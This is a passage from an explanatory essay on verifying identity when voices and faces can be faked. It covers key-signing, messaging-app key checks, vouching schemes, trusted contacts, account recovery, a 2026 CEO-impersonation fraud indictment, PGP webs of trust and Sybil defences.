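The conversation and the fingerprint guard against different attacks. If someone has broken into a genuine applicant's email and replaced the attached key, the fingerprint the applicant reads out will not match the key the signers received, and they will notice. If the person on the screen is a deepfake, the impostor will have sent their own key and will read out its fingerprint correctly, so only the conversation can expose them.

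The conversation is a better test than a single private question because signers can ask follow-up questions, which force an impostor to keep improvising. But much of kernel development happens on public mailing lists, so an impostor could give a language model years of the applicant's messages and have it suggest answers during the call. Signers would do better to ask about things that never reached the lists, such as who got lost on the way to dinner at a conference, though someone who has worked with the applicant only online may have no such memories. The instructions also let signers rely on appearance alone, which is the weakest part of the procedure now that face swaps work in live video.

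Still, the signers have to recognise the applicant only once. Afterwards they can check the applicant's signature on a message without judging a voice or a face, as long as the applicant keeps the secret key safe.

### Comparing keys in messaging apps

Users of Signal and WhatsApp can do something similar. These apps encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Before Alice can write to Bob, her phone gets his public key from the company's server. If criminals have broken into the server, or a government has coerced the company, the server could send a false key instead, and whoever made that key could read and alter the messages. Alice and Bob can detect this by comparing a number computed from their keys, or by scanning a code on each other's screens.

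Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026), in *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, say users routinely skip comparing codes or get it wrong. In earlier research they describe, attackers succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time when people compared codes over internet calls, because people checked too hastily. Other experiments showed that an attacker could imitate the voice that reads out the code. So someone who compares codes over an ordinary voice call still has to judge whether the voice is real.

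Some researchers have therefore proposed showing Alice the social media accounts linked to Bob's key, reasoning that she will recognise a friend's profile more reliably than a string of digits. Alatawi and colleagues tested what happens when a dishonest server chooses which accounts she sees.

The researchers built an Android app and a simulated malicious server, and recruited 30 people, most of whom described their security skills as proficient. They created X and Instagram accounts for a contact called Bob, as well as fake accounts with the same name and picture, linked to a false key. Each participant completed 40 trials in random order, accepting or rejecting the accounts shown in each one.

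| Accounts on the screen | Trials per person | Accepted as Bob's | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's reference accounts | 10 | 96.33% | 30.9 seconds |
| Fakes with Bob's name and picture | 10 | 93.33% | 30.8 seconds |
| Accounts of unrelated people | 20 | 2% | 12.9 seconds |

Participants took some care, spending over twice as long on the fakes as on the obvious mismatches, and about a quarter of them opened the linked accounts every time. Alatawi and colleagues report that the fakes still succeeded at high rates among those who looked most carefully. Afterwards, nobody reported having suspected a fake.

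The paper explains the result by pointing out that the app shows Alice only details that anyone can copy from Bob's public profile. If she knows nothing else about Bob's accounts, she sees the same thing whether the server is honest or not, so she must accept the fake as often as the real one, however carefully she looks. The check can work only if the server is honest, or if the screen shows something an attacker cannot forge or something Alice can compare with what she already knows.

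The experiment demonstrates that argument well, but it doesn't show how often people would mistake a fake account for a real friend's. Bob was invented, so no participant knew him, and his "genuine" accounts were only as old as the study. Alatawi and colleagues call 93 per cent a conservative lower bound because their participants were unusually skilled. That seems too strong, since skill was of little use when there was almost nothing to find. Someone looking at a fake account of a real friend might notice that ten years of holiday photographs were missing.

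Yet knowing Bob would not necessarily protect Alice. If she knows his face, the copied photograph will reassure her, much as a cloned voice reassures the clerk. She needs to know something that the app displays and the impostor has not copied, such as the exact username Bob gave her over lunch. Alatawi and colleagues would prefer to limit what the server can do, for example with a public log of keys that lets Alice's phone detect a secretly substituted key. They also recommend confirming the key through a separate channel, which for most people would mean calling the other person on a number they already have.

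## One person vouching for another

Calling back works only if somebody answers. Suppose the clerk rings the director's number and gets voicemail. The operations manager, two desks away, says, "It's genuine. I spoke to him ten minutes ago." The manager is now vouching for the caller's identity. But if the manager spoke to the same impostor, the clerk knows no more than before.

### The parts of a vouch

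The worth of a vouch depends on who gives it, how they know the person, how the listener reaches and identifies them, and what they lose if it is false. The operations manager's vouch is strong on most of these counts. He works with the director every day, the clerk can see who he is, and he would have to explain the loss if £40,000 disappeared. But what he knows about this payment comes from one phone call, so the clerk should ask whether he rang the director or received the call.

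An impostor can defeat vouching by bribing the voucher, deceiving an honest one, posing as the voucher, or finding a voucher with nothing to lose. AI does little to make a voucher such as a solicitor easier to bribe. It helps most with deceiving vouchers and posing as them, because either may require only a convincing voice on the phone.

### How official schemes use vouches

Many institutions already accept vouches for people who lack identity documents. In Britain, *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), from the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, sets rules for companies that create digital identities. The office published the final release in June 2026. In one example from the pre-release, Sarah has no documents and wants to order medicine online, so she asks her friend Casey, an accountant, to vouch for her. Britain also requires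 some passport applicants to find a countersignatory, who confirms that the photograph shows the applicant. In the United States, NIST lets identity services use "applicant references", many states let notaries rely on knowing a signer personally, and FINRA, which regulates brokers, has a rule about "trusted contacts".

| Scheme | Who can vouch | How they know the person | How the checker identifies or reaches them | What a false vouch can cost them |
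|---|---|---|---|---|
| British digital-identity vouch | Someone in a listed job, or retired from one | Well enough to vouch comfortably | Identity check to at least medium confidence | Reputation, job, possible conviction |
| British passport countersignature | Someone in a recognised profession or of good standing | For at least two years | Details supplied by the applicant | Possible prosecution |
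| NIST applicant reference | Someone with enough knowledge of the applicant | The service may require proof of the relationship | Identity check at the applicant's level or higher | Legal liability |
| Notary's personal knowledge | The notary | Through enough past dealings | The notary does the checking | Commission, lawsuits |
| Brokerage trusted contact | An adult named by the customer | No set requirement | Contact details on file | Usually nothing |

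Both digital-identity schemes first check the voucher's own identity, so an impostor cannot simply invent Casey. The British rules also limit how much a vouch can count. The strongest documents score 4 for strength, while a vouch scores at most 1 if the service has medium confidence in the voucher's identity and at most 2 if its confidence is high. When used to show that Sarah is who she claims to be, a vouch scores at most 1. It cannot replace a separate check for signs of identity fraud, and other services can accept it for only six months.

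The service must also photograph Sarah during the process, so that an impostor cannot use Casey's vouch for her later with a different face. If Casey vouches in person, by phone or by video, Sarah has to be present too. These precautions are sensible, but how far a photograph taken over a video link can be trusted depends on the service's defences against injected video.

The British list of acceptable jobs includes accountants, dentists, airline pilots and permanent school administrators. Relatives, partners and people at the same address cannot vouch, even though they usually know the applicant best. Someone with few documents may also know few people in these jobs, so the scheme could still exclude some of the people it is meant to help.

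Other schemes let more people find someone to vouch for them, including more impostors. Canada used to limit passport guarantors to a similar list, but since 2007 it has accepted most adult Canadian passport holders who have known the applicant for two years, including relatives. Vouchsafe, a British identity service, also accepts family members and close friends who have their own valid identity documents, according to a credit union's help page, *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*.

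### Reaching the real voucher

In most of these schemes, the applicant chooses who vouches for them. Vouchsafe's applicants provide their referee's contact details, and the company sends the referee a link by email or text. An impostor could give the name of a real doctor and the email address of an accomplice. The referee's identity check should expose this, so the scheme still depends heavily on documents.

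A checker can also contact the person vouching independently. In an example from the British government's earlier guidance, *How to accept a vouch as evidence of someone's identity* (2020), an employer fills in a form for someone opening a bank account, and the bank then calls the employer on a landline. As with any callback, this helps only if the bank finds the number itself.

The earlier guidance also explains why an organisation cannot vouch. A named person can answer questions if the identity turns out to be false, and only a person, such as a teacher, can recognise a pupil. An impostor who has broken into a school's email account can send an official-looking letter, but would have more trouble persuading a teacher to join a video call and claim to recognise a stranger.

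NIST distinguishes applicant references, who know the applicant, from "trusted referees", who work for the identity service and need not know the applicant. A reference can confirm a name or address, or explain that a flood destroyed the applicant's papers. Identity services must train referees to recognise forged documents, compare faces, and notice signs that someone is coaching or threatening the applicant. They must also record why they used a referee and what the referee decided. Using a reference and a referee together is probably better than using either alone, because an honest friend may know nothing about forged licences, and a trained referee who has never met the applicant cannot tell whether they are who they claim to be.

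A notary who knows the signer personally can vouch for the signer's identity as well as notarize the signature, so nobody else can pose as the voucher. The Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model for American states, requires the notary to have had past dealings with the signer that give "reasonable certainty" about the signer's identity. However, anyone who later doubts the signature has to take the notary's word that the two knew each other. California stopped accepting personal knowledge in 2008, and its notaries now rely on identity documents or on witnesses who swear to the signer's identity.

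### Trusted contacts at brokerages

FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The firm can call this person if it suspects financial exploitation or needs to confirm the customer's contact details, health, or legal guardian. The contact cannot trade or withdraw money.

Suppose a 78-year-old customer suddenly asks to move her savings abroad, and the firm calls her daughter. The daughter might say that her mother is in hospital and could not have called, or that her mother has spent months messaging a man she has never met. The second answer could expose a scam that no identity check would catch, because the mother herself wants to send the money. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets the firm temporarily hold suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over while it investigates.

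The firm can trust the daughter's answer partly because the customer named her when nothing was wrong and the firm decides when to call. This protection disappears if an impostor can change the trusted contact a week before asking for money, so firms should treat that change as carefully as a change of bank details. Some customers name nobody, or name the relative who is exploiting them.

### Why a voucher needs something to lose

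The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes allows only people in certain jobs to vouch for others, because they could damage their reputation or lose their position by vouching for a false identity. Karlan, Mobius and colleagues model a similar idea mathematically in *Trust and Social Collateral* (2009), where people can borrow money without a formal contract because they would lose valuable relationships if they failed to repay.

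Suppose Anna wants a loan from Ben, who barely knows her, and Carla is friends with both. Anna would pay up to £500 to keep Carla's friendship, and Carla would pay up to £300 to keep Ben's. If Carla vouches for the loan and Anna doesn't repay it, Carla has to cover the loss or give up Ben's friendship. She would cover up to £300, so Ben can safely lend that much on her word. The limit is the smaller of the two amounts, or the smallest amount in a longer chain of friends. If Anna has a second, unconnected friend who also knows Ben, that friend's backing adds to Carla's. Karlan and colleagues found that trust measured in this way helped predict informal borrowing in communities in Peru.

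Vouching for someone's identity works in a similar way, except that the amount at risk is whatever an impostor could steal rather than a loan. Carla's word may be good security for £300 but not for £40,000. The relationship that matters is the one between the voucher and the person relying on the vouch. A mother may value her son's friendship far more than Carla values Anna's, but if she has no relationship with the bank, she loses nothing there by lying for him. This is a fairly good argument for excluding relatives. Karlan and colleagues similarly conclude that job references are more informative when the recommender has strong ties to the employer. The professor in the earlier model of recommendation letters had no such ties.

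A dishonest voucher weighs gain against risk much as an impostor does, and will turn down a bribe if

*bribe < chance of discovery × loss on discovery*

A solicitor who would lose £500,000 in future earnings, and thinks the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, turns down bribes below £10,000. If services keep good records and the chance rises to 20 per cent, that threshold rises to £100,000. The British rules also accept people who have retired from a listed job, who may remember faces just as well but have no job to lose.

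Bribery becomes more tempting if a solicitor can vouch repeatedly, because twenty false vouches can bring in twenty bribes while risking the same career. The British rules bar anyone from vouching whom the service knows to have given a false vouch in the past five years, but a solicitor caught by one service could go to another that hasn't heard about it.

Having something to lose makes a voucher more honest and probably more careful, but no better at recognising a cloned voice. The operations manager might be willing to stake his job on the director being at the port and still be wrong.

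### Genuine passports for fugitives

According to the National Crime Agency, a British gang used corrupt countersignatories to obtain genuine passports for serious criminals, including murderers and drug traffickers. The gang paid people for the use of their identities, then applied for passports in their names with photographs of the criminals. The countersignatories vouched that the photographs showed the named applicants. A court jailed members of the gang in 2023.

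These passports would have passed document software, chip and selfie checks, because they were genuine and showed the holder's own face. Each check relied on a statement by someone the gang had chosen.

The people named on the passports had sold their identities, so they were unlikely to complain. The gang needed corrupt countersignatories because genuine ones would have known that the photographs were wrong. The best defence is probably to look for patterns across applications, such as the same countersignatory appearing unusually often, and to compare each new photograph with earlier passport photographs of the same person. The passport office could also interview some countersignatories separately about how they know the applicant, though this would help more against careless signers than against well-prepared accomplices.

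### Friends who help recover an account

People who lose a password or a phone need another way to prove who they are, and several companies have let friends help. *Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006) presents a system for workplaces where employees log in with a PIN and a small device that shows changing codes. An employee who has lost the device asks a colleague for help. The colleague recognises them, logs in with their own device, and gets a "vouchcode" to pass on. The employee enters the vouchcode and their own PIN, and receives a temporary password.

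An impostor with a clone of the employee's voice might persuade the colleague to read out a vouchcode, but would still need the PIN. The system also records which colleague vouched, so one who vouches dishonestly risks losing their job.

In *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009) tested vouching as a way for ordinary email users to regain access to their accounts. Each account holder chose four trustees in advance and needed codes from three of them. Of the 19 participants who made the effort to call their trustees, 17 (89 per cent) succeeded. That rate excludes people who never called, and some participants needed a reminder of who their trustees were.

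Schechter and colleagues also attacked the system. Emails that impersonated the account holder mostly failed to get codes from trustees. Phone calls by people close to the account holder were more worrying, and the researchers concluded that the system would need stronger protection against highly personal calls. In 2009 an attacker usually had to know the victim to make such a call, but a stranger can now copy the account holder's voice and may find enough personal details online.

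Requiring several trustees helps a lot if each one is hard to fool. If a user needs codes from at least three of four trustees, and an impostor has an independent 30 per cent chance of fooling each one, the impostor gets in 8 per cent of the time. If better clones fool each trustee 60 per cent of the time, that rises to 48 per cent. An honest user whose trustees each respond 90 per cent of the time gets in 95 per cent of the time. In practice the trustees' decisions may not be independent, because the same clone could fool all of them, or one suspicious friend could warn the rest.

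Facebook ran a similar system called Trusted Contacts, which it has since discontinued. Users chose three to five friends and needed codes from three of them. Gong and Wang (2014), in *On the Security of Trustee-Based Social Authentications*, described a "forest fire" attack on such systems. An attacker who has taken over a few accounts uses them to get codes for the owners' friends' accounts, then uses those accounts to attack more people. Because the attacker already controls the accounts that receive the codes, there is no need to fool the trustees.

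Apple and Google now offer recovery contacts. An Apple user's contact generates a short code on their own device and gives it to the locked-out user. With Google's version, introduced in 2025, the locked-out user sees a number and tells it to the contact, who selects it on their own phone within 15 minutes. An impostor who fools one contact can pass this check, though the companies may apply others.

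Both companies' systems rely on the contact to recognise the person asking. Calling the friend back is not always enough, because a friend who is locked out may have lost their phone, and a thief who has it can answer the call. It is safer to meet in person or ask about something that is not on the phone. If the contact can't do either, they can refuse. This will annoy the friend, but most people can manage without their email for a day.

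### The $129 million indictment

In November 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, over a series of frauds in which the impostors allegedly supplied someone to vouch for them. The scheme allegedly took about $129 million from companies around the world. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The United States has asked for their extradition. No court has tested the allegations, and the men are presumed innocent.

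The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026. It targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). A typical fraud allegedly went like this:

1. An employee received an email in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction.
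2. On a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The supposed chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, who was also working on the deal.
4. A member of the group played the lawyer and told the employee where to send the money.

One such email, sent to an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024, came through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached. It named an outside lawyer to contact about arranging a compliance call that day. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), which takes these details from the indictment, adds that the group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up the lawyer could have confirmed that the lawyer existed, but not that the person on the phone was that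 lawyer.

Prosecutors say Soall mainly posed as British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script was meant to persuade employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues. Brinsa writes that it used insider-trading rules to explain the secrecy. It also included a reply for employees who wondered whether any colleagues had signed the non-disclosure agreement, which was that the chief executive had expected the question and the answer was "not yet".

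Accounts differ on how much the group used AI to impersonate the lawyers. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the group used it to look and sound like them. But an employee who had never met the lawyer wouldn't have known his voice, so a confident man with a script could have been convincing without AI. At Fideuram, by contrast, the victim knew the lawyer whose voice he thought he heard.

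ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses at six organisations, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses total about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the other victims lost similar amounts on average, about 24 companies paid in all, or roughly 1 per cent of the at least 2,000 targets. This estimate is rough, because prosecutors may have listed the larger losses, but it suggests that the fraud could fail almost every time and still bring in large sums.

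The money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, and then into cryptocurrency, as Greig reports. Hazan allegedly handled the laundering.

### Why the caller's lawyer proves nothing

The employees seemed to have two people confirming the deal, but the supposed chief executive had chosen the second. A real chief executive's lawyer and an impostor's accomplice would both say that the deal was genuine, so that answer is no evidence, however distinguished the lawyer. It may even do harm if it persuades employees to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

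To get an independent answer, the employee has to choose the voucher and find the contact details. They could look up the law firm's switchboard number and ask for the lawyer. A lawyer who has never heard of the deal will probably say so, but one working on a real, secret deal may refuse to discuss it with an unknown caller. Calling the chief executive on a number already on file is a better test.

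An impostor can plausibly insist on confidentiality because some real deals are secret. To counter this, a company can name in advance two senior people whom staff may always consult about a payment, however secret. If a caller who sounds like the chief executive tells an employee to consult neither of them, that instruction breaks a known rule, and the employee can hold the payment without deciding whether the voice is real.

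Someone else can also stop a payment after the employee has been deceived. According to Brinsa, the fraudsters persuaded the employee at the New York investment bank to authorise a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. The indictment does not explain why, but staff may have noticed something odd about the receiving account or followed a routine check unrelated to the call. A month later, the Rhode Island bank allegedly lost its $2.7 million to the same approach.

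## Networks of vouching

When the operations manager vouches for a caller, the clerk can trust someone the clerk doesn't know. A web of trust extends this to longer chains of people who certify each other's identities. Newcomers join through these chains, so two people who have never met can check each other's identities through friends of friends. Programmers have built such networks since the early 1990s, mainly to protect email and software.

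### How PGP's web of trust works

The best-known web of trust developed around PGP, an encryption program from 1991, and its free counterpart GnuPG. Every user has a secret key and a matching public key. Anyone can make a key with Grace's name and email address on it, so Alice needs evidence that a key labelled "Grace" belongs to Grace. Other users provide that evidence by signing the key.

Alice has to make two separate judgements, which the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* calls validity and trust. Validity is how certain she is that a key belongs to the person named on it, and trust is how far she relies on that person to check other people's keys. She may be sure that a key is her brother's and still not rely on his signatures, because she is also sure he would sign any key without checking it.

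Alice sets how much she trusts each person, and GnuPG calculates which keys are valid. By default, it treats a key as valid if Alice, one signer she fully trusts, or three signers she marginally trusts have signed it. The signers' own keys must also be valid. David Shaw explained in *disjunct paths* that GnuPG follows a chain for at most five steps unless the user changes the limit.

The developers of GnuPG test the rule with a small example. Alice has signed Bobby's key. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, and those three have signed Grace's.

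| What Alice tells GnuPG | Keys of Carol, David and Frank | Grace's key |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts Bobby fully | Valid | Unknown |
| She also trusts Carol and David marginally | Valid | Marginal, with two of the three signatures it needs |
| She also trusts Frank marginally | Valid | Valid |
| She cuts the longest chain to two steps | Valid | One step too far away |

Grace's three signers are not fully independent, because Alice knows which keys belong to Carol, David and Frank only from Bobby's signatures. Alice also trusts Bobby fully, so a thief with his secret key could sign a false key in Grace's name, and Alice's software would accept it on that signature alone.

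Setting trust by hand is tedious in a large organisation, so GnuPG also lets users delegate it. Alice can tell the software to trust anyone whom her head of security trusts. The Linux Foundation warns that an attacker then needs only the key at the top to get into the whole organisation.

### One attacker with many identities

Requiring more signatures does not necessarily make a network safer. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, considered giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring *n* signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive *n* people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, replied that this would fail because one person can hold many keys. An attacker could make *n* keys and sign with all of them.

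Researchers call an attacker's false identities Sybils. A network that lets its members vouch freely is highly vulnerable to them, because once an attacker gets one Sybil accepted, it can vouch for a thousand more, and they can vouch for each other. John Douceur, who first analysed the problem, showed that nobody can prevent such attacks without special assumptions.

A central authority could stop one person from creating many fake identities, or Sybils, by issuing one credential per person after checking, for example, a driving licence. But Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) point out in *SybilGuard* that users around the world may not agree on an authority, and that demands for sensitive information scare people away. Some simpler tests fail because attackers can steal internet addresses and get visitors to their own websites to solve puzzles meant for humans. Watching how accounts behave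 does not help much either, because a Sybil can behave well until the attack.

*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) shows that a network gets little protection if it judges each member separately. If the network accepts anyone with three signatures from accepted members, an attacker who steals three well-chosen members' keys can get any number of Sybils accepted. An attacker without stolen keys needs to trick members into making about nine false signatures, which is enough to get three Sybils accepted, and those three can sign for the rest. Levien's example of such a trick is a forged email from a supposed friend asking for a certificate, which is impersonation fraud on a small scale. PGP users have some protection because each user decides manually whose signatures count.

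### Limiting the flow of trust

Both main defences against Sybils rely on the fact that an attacker can create fake accounts for free but must deceive a real person to get a link to an honest member. Such a link is called an attack edge. If each attack edge lets in only a few Sybils, the attacker gains nothing by creating a million of them.

Levien used this idea for Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he launched in November 1999, building on *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics for Public Key Certification*, his earlier paper with Alex Aiken. Trust flows through the site from a few founding members. Each member can take in a limited amount, uses one unit to be accepted, and can pass the rest to people they have certified. Members close to the founders can take in more. The software finds the largest total flow the network can carry and accepts everyone it reaches.

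In Levien's illustration, one member has a capacity of 9 and can pass on 8 units, and the next has a capacity of 3 and can pass on 2. If a fraudster talks the member with a capacity of 3 into certifying a Sybil, which then certifies 10,000 others, only 2 units can get through, so at most two Sybils get in. Deceiving the member with a capacity of 9 as well would let in at most eight more. In general, the number of Sybils is at most the sum of (capacity − 1) over all the members the attacker has deceived.

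This protection can also exclude honest people. If the deceived member with 2 units to pass on has also certified two newcomers whom nobody else knows, the newcomers compete with the Sybils for those units, and one or both may be left out.

*The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* objects that an attacker might persuade deceived members to certify each other as well as Sybils. This could bring more deceived members close to the founders and raise their capacity, so the number of Sybils could grow with the square of the attacker's effort. Matt Brubeck replied that Levien's proof holds if the attacker can get deceived members to certify only Sybils, not each other. The objection seems right in practice, since someone who can be tricked into certifying a stranger could probably be persuaded to certify another deceived member too.

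Levien reports that Advogato worked well, with over 1,000 active members and very little spam or abuse, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. An account let its owner post articles and edit project pages, so attackers had little money to gain from breaking in.

### Random walks through a network of friends

SybilGuard applies the same idea without founders or a central computer. It relies on walks through a network of friends, in which each step leads to a random friend of the last person. In a well-connected network, the walk could be almost anywhere after a few steps, regardless of where it began. Researchers call such a network fast mixing. A walk that begins among honest members will rarely reach the Sybils, because it can only get there through one of the few attack edges.

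SybilGuard uses a special kind of walk, called a random route:

1. Each member makes a fixed, random list that pairs every friend a route can arrive from with a friend it goes to next. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.
2. Each member sends out routes of a set length, about 2,000 steps in a network of a million. People along a route record the key of the member who sent it.
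3. An existing member accepts a newcomer if enough of the member's routes cross the newcomer's and the newcomer's key is on record where they cross.

Two honest members' routes will probably cross, for the same reason that in a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. A Sybil's route can reach the honest part of the network only through an attack edge. Sybil routes that enter through the same edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes are 2,000 steps long, that path has room for fewer than 2,000 different keys, however many Sybils the attacker makes.

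*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, improved on SybilGuard by using many short routes. The number of Sybils accepted per attack edge grows as √*n* × log *n* in SybilGuard but only as log *n* in SybilLimit, where *n* is the number of honest members. With a million honest members, √*n* is 1,000 and log *n* (to base 2) is about 20.

| A million honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
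| Sybils per attack edge by the formula, constants aside | 20,000 | 20 |
| Sybils per attack edge in simulations | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to outnumber honest members | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Attack edges beyond which the guarantee fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

Short routes are also less likely to cross an attack edge. The chance is at most the route's length times the number of attack edges, divided by the number of honest members. With 100 attack edges and a million honest members, that is up to 20 per cent for a route of 2,000 steps and up to 0.2 per cent for one of 20 steps. A later system, Gatekeeper, does better when there are few attack edges, because its limit depends on their number instead of the size of the network (Tran, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Social-Network-based Sybil-resilient Node Admission Control*).

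These guarantees limit how many false identities get in, which matters for voting, product reviews or file storage, but CEO fraud needs only one false identity. SybilLimit isn't designed to establish who owns a key in real life, so an impostor with one link to an honest member may well pass as the managing director.

### Do real social networks fit the assumptions?

The guarantees hold only if the network of honest members is fast-mixing and an attacker can create few links to them. In SybilGuard, a link means a strong relationship, such as that between colleagues or relatives. Each pair of friends agrees on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. If they use the phone, an impostor could now make the call in a friend's cloned voice.

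Yu and colleagues tested the first assumption on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. They found that a walk of 10 to 20 steps was long enough in all three, even though people in them form close groups. But Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, found that many networks mix more slowly than these defences require. Networks of people who really know each other tend to be among the slow ones, even though their links are the hardest to fake.

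Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared several of these systems in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* and found that they all work in much the same way, by favouring people who are closely connected to a member they already trust. In a network of separate communities, honest people in a distant community therefore look much like Sybils. An attacker can also improve their chances by seeking links close to the trusted member.

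The defences also depend on Sybils clustering together behind a few attack edges. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang et al., 2011) studied more than 600,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had instead befriended ordinary users and blended in among them. If each Sybil has its own links to honest people, a limit of ten Sybils per attack edge excludes none of them.

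Attack edges were evidently easy to create on sites like Renren, and impersonation makes them easier. For *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (2009), Bilge and colleagues copied the profiles of real Facebook users and sent friend requests to those users' contacts. More than 60 per cent accepted, although they were already friends with the real user, while fewer than 30 per cent accepted requests from invented people. At a 60 per cent success rate, an attacker would need only about 830 requests to create the 500 attack edges that defeat SybilGuard in a network of a million, and about 167,000 requests to defeat SybilLimit.

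This shows what happens when people create links casually, as members of a real web of trust have sometimes done. It is not quite a fair test of SybilGuard, since its designers say that a link should mean far more than an online friendship.

### The unofficial card in Oaxtepec

Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, relies on a PGP web of trust to decide who may change its software. According to *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005), an applicant at that time needed a current developer to check that their photo ID matched their face and the name on their key, and then sign the key. Developers are supposed to sign only on first-hand evidence, so they should refuse if a friend brings them someone else's ID card and key fingerprint.

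Many developers collected signatures at key-signing parties, where dozens of people checked each other's identity papers in one session. Debian's *Debconf6 Keysigning Party* (2006) announced one for 19 May 2006 in Oaxtepec, Mexico. Martin Krafft, a Debian developer, brought an ID card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country. According to Gunnar Wolf's *What defines an identity?* (2014), Krafft first showed his German ID and later switched to the Transnational Republic card.

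Krafft wrote that only one person in ten had told him they would not sign. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006) pointed out that this figure missed people like him, who had noted down the keys they would not sign but said nothing at the party. The fair measure was how many signatures Krafft later received from people who had seen the card, and without that number nobody can say how many signers the card fooled.

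The card gave Krafft's real name, so he was not impersonating anyone, and he thought this distinction was important. Manoj Srivastava, who started the thread, called the stunt "an act of bad faith" and wondered what Krafft had done at other signing parties.

One signer, Junichi Uekawa, defended his judgement by writing that the card had looked as official as any, and that most people do not know what other countries consider official. Another developer asked whether he had really thought there was a country called the Transnational Republic. Uekawa had a good point, though. A German developer at a party in Mexico has no training in checking Japanese or Brazilian papers, and no software to check them. Even software bought for this purpose often fails, as the American government's tests of document checks showed.

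The signatures therefore meant less than people assumed. Alice's software treats a signature from a trusted developer as evidence of who owns a key, but the developer may only have glanced at an unfamiliar card after an hour in a long queue. Wolf concluded that people had joined in because it was a social ritual, and that they were diluting the web of trust.

Stricter paper checks would have created a different problem. One developer in the thread said he would sign only for people whose passport exactly matched the name on their key. Another replied that his passport could never match, because the passport office's software assumed that every name contains a space. His ID cards with the correct name came from bodies such as an Austrian caving society, which he thought much more "fake" than the Transnational Republic. His colleagues could easily have confirmed his identity if the rule had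 let them rely on knowing him.

Debian has kept the custom, and its developers organised another signing party for their 2025 conference.

### The keyserver flooding of 2019

For years, PGP users relied on public keyservers to find other people's signatures. These servers copied keys and signatures from one another. Anyone could add a signature to anybody's key, and the servers had no good way to remove one.

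In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used this weakness against Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two prominent members of the PGP community. They attached so many junk signatures to the two men's keys that, according to Hansen, importing either key would probably break a vulnerable copy of GnuPG. Gillmor wrote in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that people had known about the problem for years. An earlier attack on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's founder, had added about 5,000 signatures, and the June attacks were much larger.

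This attack stopped people from checking keys. It involved no impersonation, but it could have helped an impostor who wanted users to skip the check. Junk signatures are easy to make, and software that follows GnuPG's rule would have given them no weight when judging the key. But servers still had to store them and users had to download them, so worthless vouches could do harm without convincing anyone.

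anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers. GnuPG's developers soon changed the program to ignore other people's signatures on keys that it gets from keyservers. This kept the software working, but it also removed the easiest way for strangers to find a chain of vouches between them.

Many software projects have since moved away from webs of trust. *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes sigstore, which confirms a developer's identity through an account with a company such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft. Developers no longer have to look after a long-lived secret key or find people to sign it. But they depend on a few large companies, and a thief who takes over a developer's account can sign as that developer.

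### Signatures from people who have worked together

The Linux kernel's developers kept their web of trust but stopped using keyservers for it. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Ryabitsev (2019) had doubted that flooding would disrupt their work, mainly because of how they updated their keys. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that he now keeps their public keys in a single repository. A stranger cannot flood it because a person decides what goes in.

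A new key needs a signature from someone already in the Linux kernel developers' key repository, so every chain of signatures leads back to Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer (*Kernel developer PGP keyring*). Because the network has only one root, the theft of Torvalds's secret key would seriously compromise it. But most kernel developers already rely on Torvalds to decide what goes into the kernel, and an agreed starting point makes Sybils (fake identities) much less useful, since even ten thousand fake developers who vouch for each other can't join unless a real member signs for one of them.

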